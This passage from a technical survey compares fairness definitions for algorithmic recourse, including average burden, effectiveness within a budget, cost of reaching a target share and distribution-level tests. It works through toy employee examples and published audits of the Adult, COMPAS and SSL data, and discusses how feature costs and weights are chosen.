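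*FaiR-N* (2020), a paper on training fair neural networks, uses a version of burden that avoids this. It gives accepted people a cost of zero and averages over the whole group. If each group has ten employees, group 1's figure starts at 1.1 and rises to 1.12 after the two extra refusals. If every refusal had a cost of 1, this version would equal the rejection rate, and comparing it between groups would test statistical parity. The drawback is that a high figure can mean either that the classifier refuses many people or that those it refuses face high costs. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), an overview of the field, describes another variant that combines burden with the false negative rate, the share of qualified people whom the classifier refuses.

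Cavus and Yardimci subtract the privileged group's average cost from the unprivileged group's and replace any negative result with zero. For the ten employees, the result is 0.2 if group 1 is the unprivileged group and 0 if group 0 is. A score of zero can therefore mean either that the groups have equal average costs or that the unprivileged group has a lower average cost.

### People whom no action helps

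Suppose the employee with a cost of 6 has no effective action, perhaps because the auditor removed the only one that worked for her. Her recourse cost becomes a fixed penalty, which Kavouras and colleagues write as c∞. The auditor can include this penalty in the group's average or leave her out.

Leaving her out gives the conditional mean recourse cost:

$$\overline{\operatorname{rc}}^{*}(A,G)=\frac{\sum_{x\in G^{*}}\operatorname{rc}(A,x)}{|G^{*}|}$$

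Here G* contains only the members who have at least one effective action. If every member has one, the average over G* equals the average over the whole group. For group 1, the conditional mean is now 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25, against 2.0 for group 0. Group 1 appears much better off than before because its worst-placed member no longer has any action that would lead to the promotion, and so is left out of the average.

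Including her makes the verdict depend on the size of the penalty:

| Penalty c∞ | 4 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for group 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Average for group 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 21.0 |
| Group worse off | Group 0 | Neither | Group 1 | Group 1 |

The reason is clearer if s stands for the share of a group that has recourse:

$$\overline{\operatorname{rc}}=s\cdot\overline{\operatorname{rc}}^{*}+(1-s)\cdot c_\infty$$

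With a very large penalty, the second term outweighs the first, and the comparison depends almost entirely on which group has more people without recourse. Equal effectiveness already measures this without using costs. With a small penalty, having no recourse can count as less of a burden than having high-cost recourse.

Kavouras and colleagues describe the penalty only as some maximum cost. An obvious choice is the cost of the most expensive action on the list, but then adding an action that helps nobody can change which group is judged worse off. Group 0 is worse off when the most expensive action has a cost of 4, but group 1 is worse off if the auditor adds a useless action with a cost of 10.

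The conditional mean is also undefined when nobody in a group has recourse, because there is no one to average over. In the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, Kavouras and colleagues examined men over 45 who faced a felony charge and had no juvenile record. Reducing the charge to a misdemeanour would reverse the prediction for 7.14% of the white defendants and none of the Black defendants, which corresponds to one man out of 14 and none out of 33. The audit gave this subgroup an infinite unfairness score, tied for the highest in the dataset. If the action had also failed for that one white man, there would have been no gap between the groups.

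### A limit on what people can spend

Some actions are too expensive to be realistic, for instance because nobody could complete them before the next round of promotions. A cost budget c is the most that an action may cost and still count. The effectiveness-cost distribution, written ecd, gives the share of a group that can reverse the decision within each budget. Equal effectiveness within budget requires this share to be the same for both groups at the chosen budget:

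$$\operatorname{ecd}(c;A,G_0)=\operatorname{ecd}(c;A,G_1)$$

For the ten employees, the verdict depends on the budget:

| Budget c | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 40% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Group 1 | 60% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Group worse off | Group 0 | Group 0 | Group 1 | Neither |

Kavouras and colleagues use a budget of 2 in their example and conclude that the classifier is unfair to group 0, the group with the lower average cost. The employee with a cost of 6 still counts as one person out of five who cannot achieve recourse within that budget, but how far she exceeds it no longer matters, so the result would be the same if her cost were 600.

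A budget should be based on what people can do in the time they have, but Kavouras and colleagues derived the budgets for their audits from the data. For every subgroup, they computed the lowest cost at which at least half of each protected group could reverse the decision. They then used the 30th, 60th and 90th percentiles of these costs as budgets, a choice they acknowledge was arbitrary. For the Adult data split by sex, the budgets were 5, 10 and 18.

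Budgets of this kind cannot show that the cost of recourse is too high for everyone. If a new classifier doubled the cost of reversing every refusal, the budgets would also double, and the same share of each group would still be within them.

The verdict also flips with the budget in real data. SSL is a dataset from Chicago that includes people's arrest records and gang affiliations. One subgroup in the audit consists of people with a gang affiliation and two narcotics arrests who also share two other features. These are the results when Kavouras and colleagues compared its Black and white members:

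| Budget c | Gap in the share who can reverse the decision | Group worse off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 points | White |
| 2 | 4.3 points | White |
| 10 | 15.1 points | Black |

About 32% of the white members can reverse the decision, compared with about 17% of the Black members, but a larger share of the Black members can do so at low cost. The conditional mean cost is 0.95 higher for the white members, so they are worse off by that measure. That mean covers only members who can reverse the decision, so it includes white members with high-cost recourse but leaves out Black members with none.

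### Affordable for one person or for everyone

The shares in the ten-employee table count each person whose own recourse cost is within the budget. The formal definition is stricter. Kavouras and colleagues first select the in-budget actions, which are those that cost at most c for every member of the group:

$$A_c=\{a\in A : \operatorname{cost}(a,x)\le c\ \text{for all}\ x\in G\}$$

They then compute the group's effectiveness using only these actions, so an action that is too costly for one member is unavailable to the whole group.

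The six employees from the earlier example show the difference. Training raises an employee's efficiency to 8 and bigger projects raise their contract value to 8, so the cost of each action depends on where the employee starts. Taking the cost as the number of points gained:

| Employee | Race | Cost of training | Cost of bigger projects | Cheapest action that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 | Bigger projects, 4 |
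| B | 0 | 2 | 3 | Bigger projects, 3 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 3 | None |
| D | 1 | 6 | 1 | Training, 6 |
| E | 1 | 4 | 1 | Training, 4 |
| F | 1 | 3 | 4 | None |

A, B and E each have an action that works for them within a budget of 4. Counted individually, two thirds of race 0 and one third of race 1 can reverse the decision. Under the formal definition, training is not an in-budget action for race 1, because its cost for D is 6. This rules it out for E too, even though E's own cost is within budget, so the share for race 1 falls to zero and the gap between the races doubles from 33 to 67 percentage points.

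The two calculations agree whenever an action costs every member of a group the same. That is the case in the FACTS audits, where actions change only features whose starting values the whole subgroup shares. An auditor whose costs vary from person to person should use the share of people whose own recourse cost is at most c:

$$\frac{|\{x\in G : \operatorname{rc}(A,x)\le c\}|}{|G|}$$

### The cost of helping a given share

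Instead of fixing a budget and comparing shares, an auditor can fix a share and compare budgets. Equal cost of effectiveness holds when the lowest budget at which a share φ of the group can reverse the decision is the same for both groups:

$$\operatorname{ecd}^{-1}(\varphi;A,G_0)=\operatorname{ecd}^{-1}(\varphi;A,G_1)$$

Here φ is a target for the group as a whole, not a hurdle for each action as in equal choice. The ten employees give these results:

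| Target share φ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for group 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Budget for group 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Group 0 is worse off at φ = 0.8 and group 1 is worse off at φ = 1. At φ = 0.5 the measure is the median cost, which is lower for group 1 even though the mean cost is lower for group 0.

In the macro viewpoint, the budget is the cost of a single programme that works for at least a share φ of the group. Kavouras and colleagues recommend this version for an institution that wants to support a disadvantaged group but can offer only a limited number of actions.

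The audit assigns a cost of 2 to a change of employment sector, 4 to a change of occupation, and 2 to each step up in weekly hours. Among married clerical workers at φ = 0.7, the lowest-cost sufficient action for men is to move into management and either become self-employed or work overtime, for a total cost of 6. Women need all three changes, for a total cost of 8. The unfairness score is the difference, 2.

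Small changes in φ have large effects on the score, as they did on the number of options. At φ = 0.72, the lower-cost actions no longer work for enough of the men, so men need the same three changes as women and the score is 0. At φ = 0.75, no listed action works for enough of the women, while one still works for 80% of the men, so the women's cost and the score are both infinite. Above φ = 0.8, neither sex can reach the target and the verdict is "fair".

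An infinite score means that one group can reach the target share and the other cannot at any cost. The gap between them need not be large. Among never-married white people aged 41 to 50, marrying would reverse the prediction for 70.49% of the women, and the best listed action for the men would reverse it for a share about 11 percentage points lower. At φ = 0.7 the score is therefore infinite, against men. At φ = 0.71 neither sex would reach the target, and the same classifier would count as fair.

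Among salespeople aged 41 to 50, the gap between men and women is much larger, at about 33 points. Their score is infinite at φ = 0.3, when only the men reach the target, and they count as fair at φ = 0.7, when neither sex does. In the Adult data split by sex, 1,673 of roughly 12,900 subgroups tied for most unfair at φ = 0.3 in the macro version. This score cannot rank the tied subgroups, but the largest share that each group can reach would separate them.

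*FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) adds a parameter k to both the budget question and the target-share question, where k is the number of different accepted profiles that a group may be directed towards. For the budget question, the auditor fixes a maximum cost and finds the k profiles that serve the largest share of the group. For the target-share question, the auditor fixes the share and finds the k profiles that minimise the highest cost anyone faces. When k = 1, everyone must reach the same profile, which is close to the macro viewpoint. As k grows, people have more choice and the results approach the micro viewpoint. Each person can reach only profiles connected to their own by a chain of small, permitted steps between real data points.

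Both problems are NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. For the second problem, Fragkathoulas and colleagues offer an exact method, which can be slow, and a faster one whose answer can be up to twice the lowest possible cost. The faster method could therefore report costs of 3 and 6 for two groups that each have a true cost of 3, and the difference would come from the algorithm, not the classifier.

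### Comparing the whole distribution

An auditor who does not want to choose a budget or a target share can compare the groups at every budget at once. Fair effectiveness-cost trade-off requires the two distributions to be identical, so that the largest gap between them, D, is zero:

$$D=\max_c\,|\operatorname{ecd}(c;A,G_1)-\operatorname{ecd}(c;A,G_0)|=0$$

D is the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, a standard measure of how far apart two samples are. For the ten employees it is 0.2. D does not show which group is worse off. Group 0 is 20 points behind at every budget from 1 up to 3, and group 1 is 20 points behind from 3 up to 6.

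The average cost can also be read off these distributions, because it equals the area above the curve:

$$\overline{\operatorname{rc}}(A,G)=\int_0^\infty \bigl(1-\operatorname{ecd}(c;A,G)\bigr)\,dc$$

Group 0 is 0.2 behind over a stretch of length 2, which adds 0.4 to its average relative to group 1's. Group 1 is 0.2 behind over a stretch of length 3, which adds 0.6 to its average relative to group 0's. These two areas partly cancel, leaving group 1's average 0.2 higher.

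Fragkathoulas and colleagues also use areas. They add up the share of a group that can reverse the decision over a range of budgets, to avoid results that depend on one fixed setting. The result still depends on the range chosen. Without a limit on k, the areas over budgets from 0 to 6 are 4.0 for group 0 and 3.8 for group 1, so group 1 is worse off. Over budgets from 0 to 3, the areas are 1.0 and 1.4, so group 0 is worse off. Stopping at a maximum budget has the same effect as giving everyone who can't reverse the decision within it a penalty equal to that maximum. The two groups tie when the range ends at 5, which is also the penalty at which their averages were equal.

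One subgroup from the Adult data is simple enough to work through completely. It consists of never-married private-sector employees aged 35 to 41, whom Kavouras and colleagues compared by race. In their cost function, marrying has a cost of 10, because it changes two features with a weight of 5 each. A capital gain of $15,024 adds about 0.15, and moving into an older age band adds 10. The published percentages fit a group of 175 white and 19 non-white people with these recourse costs:

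| Cheapest action that works | Cost | White | Non-white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marry | 10 | 70 | 3 |
| Marry and have the capital gain | 10.15 | 104 | 16 |
| Marry, have the capital gain and be older | 20.15 | 1 | 0 |

These figures match the published scores. With a budget of 10, 40% of the white group and 16% of the non-white group can reverse the decision, a gap of 24 points. Nobody can with a budget of 1.15 and everybody can with 21, so the classifier is fair at both. For 30% of each group to be able to reverse the decision (φ = 0.3), the white group needs a budget of 10 and the non-white group needs 10.15, which gives a score of 0.15. At φ = 0.7, both need 10.15. The average cost is 0.021 higher for the white group, entirely because of one person who would have to be older.

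The 24-point gap exists only for budgets between 10, the exact cost of marrying, and 10.15. Whether that makes it a trivial artefact of the chosen budget depends on the weight the auditor gave to capital gains. The extra 0.15 stands for a capital gain of $15,024, which most people would find hard to arrange.

### What the statistical test can detect

Two groups rarely have exactly the same distribution, even if the classifier treats them alike, because each group contains a limited number of people. Kavouras and colleagues therefore allow the largest gap to be above zero, as long as it is below a threshold:

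$$\sqrt{-\ln(\alpha/2)\cdot\frac{|G_0|+|G_1|}{2\,|G_0|\,|G_1|}}$$

α is the significance level, the probability of flagging a gap when the two groups come from the same distribution. At the usual 5% level, −ln(0.025) is about 3.69. With five people in each group, the fraction is 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2, and the threshold is √0.74 ≈ 0.86. With 100 people in each group, the fraction is 0.01 and the threshold is about 0.19.

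The classifier passes for the ten employees, since their largest gap is 0.2. With five people in each group, the gap is always a multiple of 0.2, and the classifier fails only if the gap is 1, which requires a budget at which everyone in one group can reverse the decision and nobody in the other can. If the company had a hundred refused employees in each group with the same shares at each cost, the gap would still be 0.2, but the classifier would fail.

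Kavouras and colleagues call a classifier below the threshold "fair with confidence α", but this is misleading because the test only checks whether the data contradict the assumption that the groups are equal. With few people, almost no result can contradict it. Lowering α, which normally makes a test more demanding, makes this one easier to pass. At the 1% level, the threshold for a hundred people per group rises to 0.23, so the gap of 0.2 no longer counts as unfair.

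Real subgroups are often small enough for this to matter. The never-married employees include 175 people in one group and 19 in the other, so the threshold is about 0.33 and their gap of 24 points would pass. Cavus and Yardimci's test set from the German credit data contained only 14 refused applicants from the unprivileged group and 22 from the privileged one, which gives a threshold of 0.46. They attribute the wide variation in their results on this dataset to its small size.

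To show that two groups are nearly equal, an auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor first states the largest acceptable gap, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. This takes many more people. Suppose the acceptable gap is 10 percentage points at a single budget and about half of each group can reverse the decision. Even if the sample shows no gap, the auditor needs about 190 people in each group to get a 95% confidence interval narrow enough to rule out larger gaps.

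The auditor needs the test only to draw conclusions about future applicants or about the classifier in general. If the ten employees are everyone the company refused, and the auditor only wants to describe them, the 20-point gap at a budget of 2 is a fact about them and no test is necessary.

The threshold also applies only to the micro viewpoint, in which each person contributes one cost to the distribution. In the macro viewpoint, the curve gives the success rate of the best single action at each budget, not a distribution of individual costs, so the formula is not justified there.

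Searching through many subgroups can also turn up gaps that are due to chance. The audit of the Adult data by sex covered more than 12,000 subgroups. If women and men had identical underlying distributions in every one of them, a test at the 5% level could still flag about 600. Kavouras and colleagues rank subgroups by the size of the gap, without adjusting for how many they searched or how small each one is. The top-ranked subgroups need checking on new data before an auditor can treat their gaps as properties of the classifier.

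## Can all the definitions hold at once?

All the definitions can hold at once. Suppose that the refused employees of the two races form pairs, one of each race, and that the same actions work for both members of a pair at the same costs. Every share, count, budget and average is then equal for the two races, so the classifier satisfies every definition. By contrast, Popoola and Sheppard note that three definitions of predictive fairness cannot all hold when the groups contain different shares of qualified people: statistical parity, equalised odds (equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates) and calibration (a given score means the same chance of being qualified in each group).

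Exact pairs are rare, so an auditor who has confirmed one definition needs to know which others follow from it. Few do.

### What identical curves guarantee

Fair effectiveness-cost trade-off, in the micro viewpoint, requires the two groups to have the same effectiveness-cost curve. Four other definitions follow from it. Effectiveness within a budget c is the height of the curve at c, so it is equal for every c. The cost of helping a share φ is the lowest budget at which the curve reaches φ, so that is equal too. Micro-effectiveness, s, is the height at which the curve levels off. Dividing the curve by s gives the curve for only those people who have recourse, and the conditional mean is the area above it:

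$$\overline{\operatorname{rc}}^{*}(A,G)=\int_0^\infty\left(1-\frac{\operatorname{ecd}(c;A,G)}{s}\right)dc$$

Two groups with the same curve have the same s and therefore the same conditional mean, unless nobody has recourse, in which case the mean is undefined.

The last step works only if the curve counts each person at their own recourse cost. Under the stricter formal definition, a group can use an action only when the budget covers its cost for every member. Suppose a single action works for everybody and costs 2 for each of the two members of group 0, but 1 and 2 for the two members of group 1. Both formal curves jump from 0 to 100% at a budget of 2, but the groups' average costs are 2 and 1.5.

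Because the curves of real groups rarely match exactly, auditors accept a small gap between them, of at most D. Effectiveness within any budget then differs by at most D, but the cost of reaching a target share can differ by any amount. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 70 in group 0 and 69 in group 1 have a recourse cost of 1, while the rest have a cost of 10. The largest gap is one percentage point, but helping 70% of the group takes a budget of 1 for group 0 and 10 for group 1. The average costs are 3.70 and 3.79. When everyone has recourse, the averages can differ by at most D times the difference between the highest and lowest costs, which here is 0.01 × 9 = 0.09.

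### Why a single pass says little about the curve

The implications do not run backwards. Take the ten refused employees and lower the highest cost in group 1 from 6 to 5:

| Group | Recourse costs | Average | Share within a budget of 5 | Cost of helping 40% | Share within a budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 100% | 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 5 | 2 | 100% | 1 | 80% |

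The classifier passes equal effectiveness, equal mean recourse, one budget test and one target-share test, but group 0 is still 20 points behind at a budget of 2.

The curves change only at costs that somebody faces, so equality at budgets of 1, 2, 3 and 5 would prove that they are identical. Comparing averages under two different penalties for people without recourse also gives more information than using one penalty. Each group's average changes linearly with the penalty, so two groups with equal averages under two penalties have equal averages under every penalty. They therefore have equal shares of people with recourse and equal mean costs among those people, but their curves may still differ.

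This matters because much recent work relies on the average. Popoola and Sheppard propose five axioms for fair explanations, and the one that covers recourse, "actionability symmetry", requires roughly equal expected cost across groups. Cavus and Yardimci also compare group averages, and the table's classifier would pass both tests.

The same objection applies outside recourse. *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024), on fair decision-making in general, argues that a minimum, a mean or a deviation each describes only one aspect of a distribution, and recommends measuring the distance between whole distributions instead. When everyone has recourse, the simplest Wasserstein distance between two sets of costs is the area between their curves. For the ten employees in the table, this distance is 0.8 even though the average costs are equal, because the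 areas where one curve is above the other are added to the areas where it is below, so they don't cancel.

The gap between the averages cannot exceed this area, but the gap at a single budget can be large even when the area is small. Among the never-married employees in the Adult data, the area is about 0.09, but the largest gap at a single budget is 24 points.

### Individual choice, shared programmes and the number of options

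Suppose one action works for everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1. Two other actions each work for a different half of group 1 and nobody in group 0. All three cost the same, so everyone can reverse the decision at the same cost. The micro curves are therefore identical, and every micro definition holds. But an institution that pays for one action per group can help all of group 0 and only half of group 1.

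Macro equality does not imply micro equality either. Suppose two actions each work for a different half of group 0, two others both work for the same half of group 1, and all four have equal cost. In each group, two actions work for half the members, and no single action works for more. The classifier therefore passes every macro test, including equal choice at any threshold. Yet everyone in group 0 has recourse, while half of group 1 has none.

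The individual-choice and shared-programme viewpoints give the same answer when the best action helps everyone any other action would help. This holds in the audits by Kavouras and colleagues, where each action raises every member's score equally, so their published subgroups are poorly suited to finding differences between the two.

Equal choice is independent of the other definitions. If one action works for 80% of group 0 and five actions each work for the same 80% of group 1, all at the same cost, the groups have identical micro and macro curves, but at φ = 0.7 group 0 has one option and group 1 has five. Conversely, if one action works for 70% of group 0 and another works for all of group 1, each group has one option at φ = 0.7, but their effectiveness differs by 30 points and their costs could differ by any amount.

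Equal counts at every φ would be stronger evidence. They guarantee equal macro-effectiveness, because a group's macro-effectiveness is the highest φ at which it still has an option. They do not guarantee equal costs, or that the same share of each group has recourse when people choose their own actions.

Ezzeddine and colleagues looked for lists of up to five actions that satisfy both equal choice and micro equal effectiveness, a combination they call hybrid fairness. On a dataset about Alzheimer's disease, their method found lists that gave women and men the same number of sufficient actions and reversed the prediction for 85% of one sex and 86% of the other. When it aimed for equal choice alone, with φ set at 0.6, the lists worked for only about 61% of each sex. Rewarding a method for the number of sufficient actions does little to favor actions whose effectiveness is well above φ. Both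 results are for lists the researchers built to be fair, so the same classifier could fail on an auditor's list.

### Whole groups and subgroups

Every definition can also give different results for a whole company and for its departments. Suppose a company has refused ten employees of each race in sales and ten of each race in engineering. In sales, the recourse cost is 1 for race 0 and 3 for race 1. In engineering, these costs are reversed. Across the company, each race has ten people at each cost, so the micro curves are identical, but within each department one race faces three times the cost of the other.

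Fragkathoulas and colleagues warn that group-level results can hide badly disadvantaged subgroups in this way. In one audit, they split each group into clusters of people who share feasible routes to acceptance. For each cluster, they computed the smallest number of accepted profiles, and the lowest maximum cost, that would cover everyone in it. Clusters of Black people needed the most profiles and had the highest maximum cost.

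Equality in every subgroup does not guarantee equality overall either. Suppose the cost is 1 for everyone in sales and 3 for everyone in engineering, whatever their race, so an audit of each department would find no difference between races. If eight of the ten refused employees of race 0 work in sales, but only two of the ten of race 1 do, the average cost is 1.4 for race 0 and 2.6 for race 1.

Whether the classifier is unfair here depends on whether a person's department is a legitimate reason for a different cost, and the framework in Popoola and Sheppard supports either answer. Its core principle is that people who are alike in every task-relevant feature should get explanations that do not depend on their protected attributes. If department is task-relevant and the explanation is each person's lowest-cost action, the classifier satisfies this principle but violates actionability symmetry,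 which compares whole groups. Actionability symmetry therefore does not follow from the principle, although the survey presents its axioms as drawn partly from it. The principle also excludes proxies for the protected attribute from the task-relevant features, so the auditor has to decide whether department is a proxy for race.

The same problem arises on a smaller scale when one person complains, because the relevant subgroup is then people like her. Raimondi and colleagues' equality of effort applies to an individual in this way, since its two averages are taken over sets of comparable people.

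### Matching the definition to the situation

With so few implications between the definitions, an auditor has to choose, and the circumstances of the decision supply most of the reasons.

The choice between the micro and macro viewpoints usually depends on who pays. When an institution pays, a higher cost for one group harms that group only if it makes the institution less willing to run the programme. But if a company reimburses whatever course each employee picks, a micro test with a spending limit describes the arrangement better, because the employees choose individually even though the company pays. Kavouras and colleagues also defend the macro viewpoint as an auditing tool regardless of who pays, because it is more intuitive and exposes biases that affect many people in the same way.

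If the people involved cannot agree on costs, the auditor can use equal effectiveness or equal choice instead. But these definitions don't detect what Gupta and colleagues call token recourse, where one group has a route that exists in name but is much harder to follow. A budget test is a possible compromise because people need to agree only on whether each action falls within the limit. Those who dispute whether a course costs 3 or 5 may still agree that nobody could finish it before the next round of promotions.

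A fixed budget also assumes that the standard doesn't change while people work towards it. Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*, point out that the longer someone takes, the more the model or the data may have changed. They propose comparing the effort and the time each group spends per successful attempt, and study both measures in simulations. Barrainkua and colleagues describe the setting as closer to ranking than to classification, because places are limited. For example, if a company offers ten promotions a year, one employee's success can prevent another from being promoted. None of the definitions below covers this situation.

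| Definition | Parameter | Viewpoint | What it ignores | Situation it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effectiveness | None | Micro or macro | Cost differences between listed actions | Nobody can agree on costs |
| Equal choice for recourse | φ, for each action | Macro | Costs; overlap between options | Costs are in dispute and people need alternatives |
| Equal effectiveness within budget | c | Micro or macro | How far each cost is from c | There is a deadline or spending limit |
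| Equal cost of effectiveness | φ, for the group | Micro or macro | Costs for people beyond the target share | An institution aims to help a set share |
| Fair effectiveness-cost trade-off | None, or α if tested | Micro or macro | Which group is worse off | Groups are large and there is no agreed limit or target |
| Equal mean recourse | Penalty c∞ | Micro | How costs are spread | Total effort matters and nearly everyone has recourse |
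| Equal conditional mean recourse | None | Micro | People without recourse | The auditor also reports effectiveness |

Every row of the table compares only refused people. Barrainkua and colleagues sort measures of recourse fairness by whether they use the recourse on offer, the classifier's decisions and people's true outcomes. They class the FACTS definitions, like those of Gupta and colleagues, as using only the recourse on offer. Suppose a classifier refuses 1,000 people in one group and 100 in another group of the same size, and reversing each refusal has the same cost. The classifier passes every test in the table, although ten times as many people in the first group have to make the effort to reverse a refusal.

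Barrainkua and colleagues also object to judging a classifier only by the gap between groups. A classifier with average costs of 5 and 5 for the two groups passes equal mean recourse, while one with averages of 2.0 and 2.2 fails, even though both groups are better off under it. They suggest also reporting the figure for the worst-off group, which is 5 for the first classifier and 2.2 for the second. Their proposal concerns the cost to people who were wrongly refused, but an auditor can apply it to any definition in the table that gives a figure for each group.

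Popoola and Sheppard summarise a 2022 survey of recourse by Karimi and others, which separates cost, validity (whether the change works), feasibility (whether the person can make it) and stability (whether it still works later). The survey finds that fairness research has concentrated on cost at the expense of feasibility and stability. The definitions in the table measure cost and validity, leave feasibility to whoever draws up the action list, and don't measure stability. An action might work for 70% of each group on the day of the audit, but for 60% of one group and 30% of the other after the company retrains its model.

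## Who decides what a change costs, and how far does the verdict depend on it?

Usually the auditor decides. A definition that compares costs needs a number for every change, and nobody publishes a price for marrying or for working a longer week. Auditors therefore write a formula with two ingredients, a rule for how far each feature moves and a weight for how hard that feature is to move:

$$\operatorname{cost}(a,x)=\sum_j w_j\,d_j$$

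Here d_j is the distance that action a moves feature j of person x, and w_j is the weight of that feature. For numerical features, Kavouras and colleagues measure distance as the difference between values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For ordered features, such as education level, they count steps. For all other features, any change counts as 1.

They then set the weights for the Adult census data by hand, from 1 for capital gains to 10 for age, with 3 for education. They call these weights indicative, and their software accepts others.

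The distance rules matter as much as the weights. A rescaled feature can never move by more than 1, so the largest capital gain in the data, $99,999, has a cost of 1, while moving up one band of weekly hours has a cost of 2. Going from a high-school diploma to a bachelor's degree takes four steps and has a cost of 12, while marrying has a cost of 10. If education had a weight of 2 instead of 3, the degree would have a cost of 8, less than marrying. Neither ranking is based on evidence about how hard people find marriage or study.

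Rescaling also makes each person's cost depend on other people's records. If one person in the data had a capital gain ten times the current maximum, the same change in capital gain would have a tenth of its present cost for everyone else.

Some auditors don't set a weight for each feature, which in effect gives every feature the same weight. Raimondi and colleagues divide each change by the feature's range and treat all features as equally important. Cavus and Yardimci use general measures such as proximity (the distance between two profiles) and sparsity (the number of features that change).

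### What one weight can change

In the earlier example of six refused employees, the two of race 0 who can reverse the decision have to gain 4 and 3 points of contract value, and the two of race 1 have to gain 6 and 4 points of efficiency. The auditor has to decide how hard a point of contract value is to gain compared with a point of efficiency:

| Cost of a point of contract value | Average cost, race 0 | Average cost, race 1 | Group that pays more |
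|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 5 | Race 1 |
| 1.43 | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | Race 0 |

The verdict reverses because each race relies on a different action. Where the groups rely on the same actions, the weights may matter much less. Among the married clerical workers in the Adult data, the two actions that each work for at least 70% of the women also each work for at least 70% of the men. If each action costs a man as much as it costs a woman, the men's cheapest sufficient action can never cost more than the women's, so the weights affect only the size of the gap.

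An auditor can report such a finding without defending any cost function, but it holds only for the chosen threshold. At φ = 0.72 the women have two sufficient actions and the men have only one of them, so no weights can make the women's cost higher than the men's.

### One price for the whole subgroup

Kavouras and colleagues accept that an auditor may set a cost badly, but argue that their method, FACTS, limits the effect of the error. In a FACTS audit, an action has the same cost for everyone in a subgroup, so a mistaken cost affects all members equally. Methods that find a separate counterfactual for each person and then average the costs don't have this protection, because changes to the same features can have very different costs for different members.

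An error in the cost function can change the verdict even when it is the same for everyone. Among the never-married employees aged 35 to 41, the gap was 24 points at a budget of 10, which is exactly the cost of marrying. If the auditor raises the weight of marital status from 5 to 6, marrying costs 11 and the gap at that budget disappears, because nobody in either group can reverse the prediction.

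Assigning a change the same cost for everyone may also be a mistake if the change is harder for members of one group. Bell and colleagues point out that equal distances to the boundary are not enough when groups differ in their ability to act on a recommendation. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives reasons why they might differ. Changing jobs may depend on local jobs, transport and caring responsibilities, none of which the dataset records.

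Among the clerical workers at φ = 0.7, the women's lowest-cost sufficient action, which includes overtime, has a cost of 8, against 6 for the men. If caring duties make overtime twice as hard for the women, their cost rises to 10 and the gap doubles. An auditor could write a cost function that assigns women and men different costs for the same action, but would need evidence for the difference, because a wrong guess could create a gap or conceal one.

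### Asking people what is hard

Evidence about cost can come from the people who would have to make the changes. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 crowd-workers 20 refused loan applications, each with two ways to get approval. In every pair, one option had the lower unweighted distance and the other had the lower distance when weighted by the researchers' own estimates of difficulty. The workers chose the option with the lower weighted distance in only 36.29% of cases, less than the 50% expected from random choice.

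The workers also disagreed with each other. One ranked credit score as the second-easiest of five features to change, and another ranked it as the hardest. In *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, the cost function made education look too easy to change and employment too hard. In *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021), human annotators judged recommendations from the position of 100 synthetic people with stated preferences. They found 60% of the recommendations reasonable when the method allowed for uncertainty about personal costs, against 33% for the strongest baseline.

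Few people could write down a cost function, but most can say which of two plans they prefer. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, ask people to compare entire plans and use the answers to estimate the cost of changing each feature. They use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every feature a strength β and sets the chance that a person prefers changing feature i to changing feature j at

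$$\frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}$$

A high β means the feature is easy to change. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) gives each person a separate cost function and learns about it from a limited number of questions, since asking about every pair would take too long.

Choudhury and colleagues fitted personal weights this way in a second study, with 41 participants over two days. Their model rules out any plan that changes a feature by more than the person will accept, then picks the plan with the lowest cost under that person's weights. It predicted 84.37% of choices. The participants responded to credit scenarios, so the study measured which plans people say they prefer, not which ones they would manage to carry out.

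Personal weights help a lender give better advice, but they are not enough to compare costs between groups. A person's choices show which changes she finds easier, but not how hard she finds them compared with someone else, because she would make the same choices if all her costs doubled. To average costs over women and over men, an auditor needs a common scale, which people's choices do not provide.

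Rankings leave even more to the designer. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) propose that people rank features by difficulty before they receive any recommendation. A formula then converts the ranks into weights, and its exponent sets how quickly the weights rise. On a scale from 1 to 7, three ranked features get weights of 1, 4 and 7 with an exponent of 1, but 1, 2.5 and 7 with an exponent of 2.

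Budde and colleagues also let people mark features that they cannot change at all. They simulated these answers on semi-synthetic loan data with four changeable features: income, savings, loan duration and loan amount. A solver that knew the true relationships between the features searched for a realistic plan for each refused applicant:

| Features each person can change | Share with a plan that works | Average cost of a plan |
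|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 0.057 |
| 3 | 79.6% | 0.070 |
| 2 | 53.9% | 0.078 |
| 1 | 22.0% | 0.077 |

Most of the harm shows up in the share of people with a plan, and very little in the average cost. If one group had more members in the lower rows, an auditor who compared only average costs could conclude that the groups were nearly equal. Budde and colleagues report that ignoring individual limits can hide disparities between socio-demographic groups in this way.

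### When one change causes another

Measuring cost by distance also assumes that people can change each feature without affecting the rest. Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues object in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020, final version 2022) that actions have downstream effects. For example, someone who earns more will probably save more too.

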